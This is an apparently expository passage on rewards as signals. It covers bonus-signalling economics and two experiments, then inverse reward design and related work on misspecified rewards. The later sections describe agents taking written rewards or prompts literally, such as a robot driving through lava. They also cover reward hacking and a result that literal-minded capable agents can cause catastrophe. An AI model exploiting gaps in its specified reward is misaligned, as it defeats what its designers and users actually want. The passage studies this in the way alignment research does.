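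The worker can also use this information elsewhere. Suppose the worker has a private project with the same cost and the same gain of 30, but no bonus. A worker who relies only on the impression goes ahead when it is good and earns 3.75 on average. One who also considers whether the employer offered a bonus on the other task earns 5, and one who knew the cost would earn 7.5. J* for the private project is 3.75, so the employer's choice of rule has given the worker usable information beyond the original observations.

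### When a bonus is not evidence

If every employer offers the same bonus, the worker learns nothing from it. Bénabou and Tirole point out that companies often pay everyone with the same job description the same way, and that much of the information such a scheme reflects may already be public. They suggest this may be why the hidden costs of rewards are less controversial in education, where children know little about their own abilities, than in the workplace.

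The inference is also weaker when the employer gains by misleading the worker, as with the withheld bonuses. Praise has the same problem, because a parent who wants a child to study has a reason to call the subject enjoyable even if it isn't. In Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, Tom makes painting a fence look like a treat by making other boys pay to do it. The trick would fail if the boys considered what Tom had to gain.

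An employer can sometimes make good news believable by spending money on it. Suppose the employer knows whether the worker's chance of success is 80% or 40%. The effort costs 30, and success is worth 50 to each of them. A worker who expects an 80% chance needs no bonus, while one who expects 40% needs a bonus of 25. The employer can show confidence by paying 10 in advance and offering no bonus:

| Worker's chance of success | Employer's profit with a bonus of 25 | Employer's profit with 10 in advance |
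|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 25 = 20 | 0.8 × 50 − 10 = 30 |
| 40% | 0.4 × 25 = 10 | 0.4 × 50 − 10 = 10 |

The employer gains nothing by misleading the less able worker, so the advance payment is credible. The payment would not prove that a task was easy, because the employer's profit from a completed task doesn't depend on how hard the worker found it.

A larger reward can also suggest that the employer has confidence in the worker. Bénabou and Tirole give the example of a company that puts a manager in charge of a new project and moves them from a fixed salary to performance pay. The company would be unlikely to give that much responsibility to someone it doubted. What the worker should infer from a reward depends on which employers gain most from offering it.

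### A laboratory test

*Bad News* (Bremzen, Khokhlova and colleagues, 2015) tested the model using the game with costs of 15 and 45. Suvorov, one of the researchers, reports that the 156 participants were students in Moscow. They played both roles and changed partners every round. Workers chose whether to pay a cost that stood for effort, and did no real work. They made this choice twice in each round, once for a joint project and once for a private project with the same cost but no bonus. The employer knew the cost in 20 rounds and not in another 12.

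Employers who knew the cost offered the bonus for 80% of hard tasks and 32% of easy ones. On the joint project, the bonus made workers with a bad impression about 64 percentage points more likely to make the effort. On the private project, it made workers about 23 points less likely to do so. This drop was small in the first ten rounds and much larger in the last ten, so participants seem to have learned what a bonus meant. When employers didn't know the cost, the bonus had no significant effect on the private project, so a general dislike of bonuses can't explain the result.

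These employers also paid bonuses for many easy tasks, so a bonus was weaker evidence of a hard task than in theory. It should have raised a worker's estimate of the cost from about 22 to 36, before accounting for the worker's impression. A worker with a good impression should still have expected a cost of about 29 after a bonus, just under the gain of 30, yet these workers also cut back on their private projects. *Bad News* concludes that most participants correctly interpreted high rewards as bad news, though some may have overreacted.

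### A company where the inference failed

*Incentive and Signaling Effects of Bonus Payments* (Deversi and Spantig, 2026) found no such effect among 401 employees and 47 managers of a software company. The hidden fact was how much colleagues cooperate. Employees in groups of three each received ten tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot earned half a token for every group member and for their manager. The manager could give up five tokens to offer a bonus of three to the biggest contributor.

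Before deciding, about half the managers learned that 369 employees in an earlier experiment had contributed 7.9 tokens on average. Their employees knew that the manager had seen the average, but not what it was. If managers paid for the bonus only when contributions were low, a bonus from an informed manager should have made employees expect lower contributions from their colleagues.

Employees expected the others to contribute 7.5 tokens on average with the bonus and 5.2 without it, and the manager's information made no significant difference. They thought managers who expected high contributions were more likely to offer the bonus, so they seem to have seen it as a reward for cooperation.

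The managers' choices would not have supported the pessimistic inference anyway. If each employee was already contributing 7.9 tokens, the group's total could rise by at most 6.3, but the manager needed a rise of 10 to recover the cost of the bonus. Even so, 75% of informed managers chose the bonus, compared with 91% of uninformed ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Deversi and Spantig say they found no evidence of signalling but did not test strongly against it, because employees did not expect managers to maximise their own earnings. The Moscow students, by contrast, had a clearer idea of what their employers wanted.

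### Written rewards as evidence of what the designer wants

In machine learning, the designer's advantage over the agent is often knowledge of the goal itself. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She designs a reward for maps with grass and dirt, and doesn't think of lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through lava, because the reward includes no penalty for it.

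In their solution, the robot treats the written reward as evidence of the true one. They compare this to a listener inferring from "some of the apples are red" that not all are, since the speaker could have said "all".

Let w̃ be the weights in the written reward, w* the weights in the true reward and M the environment that the designer had in mind. The list φ̃ contains the average features of the robot's behaviour when it pursues w̃ in M, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. The model assumes that the designer writes w̃ with probability

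P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Rewards that lead to better behaviour in M, by the designer's true standard, are therefore more likely. The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing them. Bayes' rule gives

P(w* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w*) exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

where Z(w*) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards that the designer could have written.

For example, suppose Alice can write one of two rewards, one that sends the robot along a dirt path and one that sends it across the grass. By her true standard, one route is better by a point, and the robot at first thinks each route is equally likely to be the better one. With β = 2, the probability that she writes the reward for the better route is e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%. If she writes the reward for the dirt path, the robot becomes 88% confident that she prefers that route.

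Neither route crosses lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero for both rewards. The lava weight drops out of the formula, and the robot's beliefs about lava don't change. Alice's reward thus gives the robot information about grass but not about lava, which she didn't consider.

The robot avoids lava because it judges each route by the worst reward it still considers plausible. Suppose a shortcut saves 2 points but crosses one lava cell, which the robot thinks is equally likely to be worth 5 or −5. The shortcut gains 2 on average but loses 3 in the worst case, so the robot goes around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same caution would keep a robot away from an unexpected pot of gold.

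In simulations, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into a known type of terrain. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the literal robots. The sorting also made the inference harder, because the robot had to use only the sorted terrain to find rewards that explained the designer's intended behaviour and to work out how uncertain to be about them. The method also requires the robot to know which environment the designer had in mind and to consider at least one reward close to the true one.

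### Asking the designer to choose again

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that gets more information by asking the designer a series of questions. In the paper's example, Alice adjusts the reward for a flight-booking agent until it picks the right flight from a test list. She forgets to penalise overnight flights, because the agent never wrongly chose one. The agent then asks her to choose between two imperfect rewards, one that would book an $8 daytime flight and one that would book a $6 overnight flight. She picks the first, so the agent can infer that she dislikes flying overnight.

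A perfectly rational designer who chooses once from ten rewards reveals only which is best. Comparing the rewards two at a time can reveal the full ranking, out of about 3.6 million possible orders. In simulations, asking designers to choose from small sets led to better behaviour in new environments than the original method did, after as few as five questions. Real designers might find it harder than the simulated ones did to compare two bad options.

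Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure in bits how much information a written reward conveys. If the designer's whole message has k bits, the reward can contain at most k bits of information about what the designer wants. A choice between two rewards therefore supplies at most one bit. Identifying the true reward among a million equally likely candidates, the number in most of Mindermann and colleagues' tests, takes about 20 bits. Marklund and colleagues give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits. Their agent takes its reward literally. An agent that used inverse reward design could respond to the missing information by acting cautiously or asking further questions, but it could not recover that information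 from the reward.

Other recent work also treats written goals as incomplete. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) aims to weaken learning where the written reward is likely to be far from the true one. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) extends the idea to prompts, which leave out requirements the user took for granted, so an agent can follow a prompt exactly and still do something the user didn't want.

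### Conditions for a rule to convey a fact

For a fact that is either true or false, Bayes' rule shows how far an announced rule should change the agent's mind:

odds after seeing the rule = odds before × P(rule | fact true) / P(rule | fact false)

In the warehouse, the last ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18, which raises the odds of a blocked aisle from 1:9 to 2:1.

The ratio can differ from 1 only if the designer knows the fact or something related to it. The robot could not learn anything about lava from Alice's reward, because she had not considered lava. The designer's choice must also vary with the fact. An employer who knows exactly how hard each task is conveys nothing about their difficulty by offering the same bonus for all of them.

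Finally, the agent must be able to interpret the choice, which requires some idea of the designer's alternatives and motives. An ordinary Q-learning robot has no such idea, and it can't respond to the notice at all unless the notice is one of its inputs. If it is, and the controller's habits stay the same, the robot can learn to avoid the aisle when the notice is up without modeling the controller's reasons, just as an agent can learn the code behind a small bonus.
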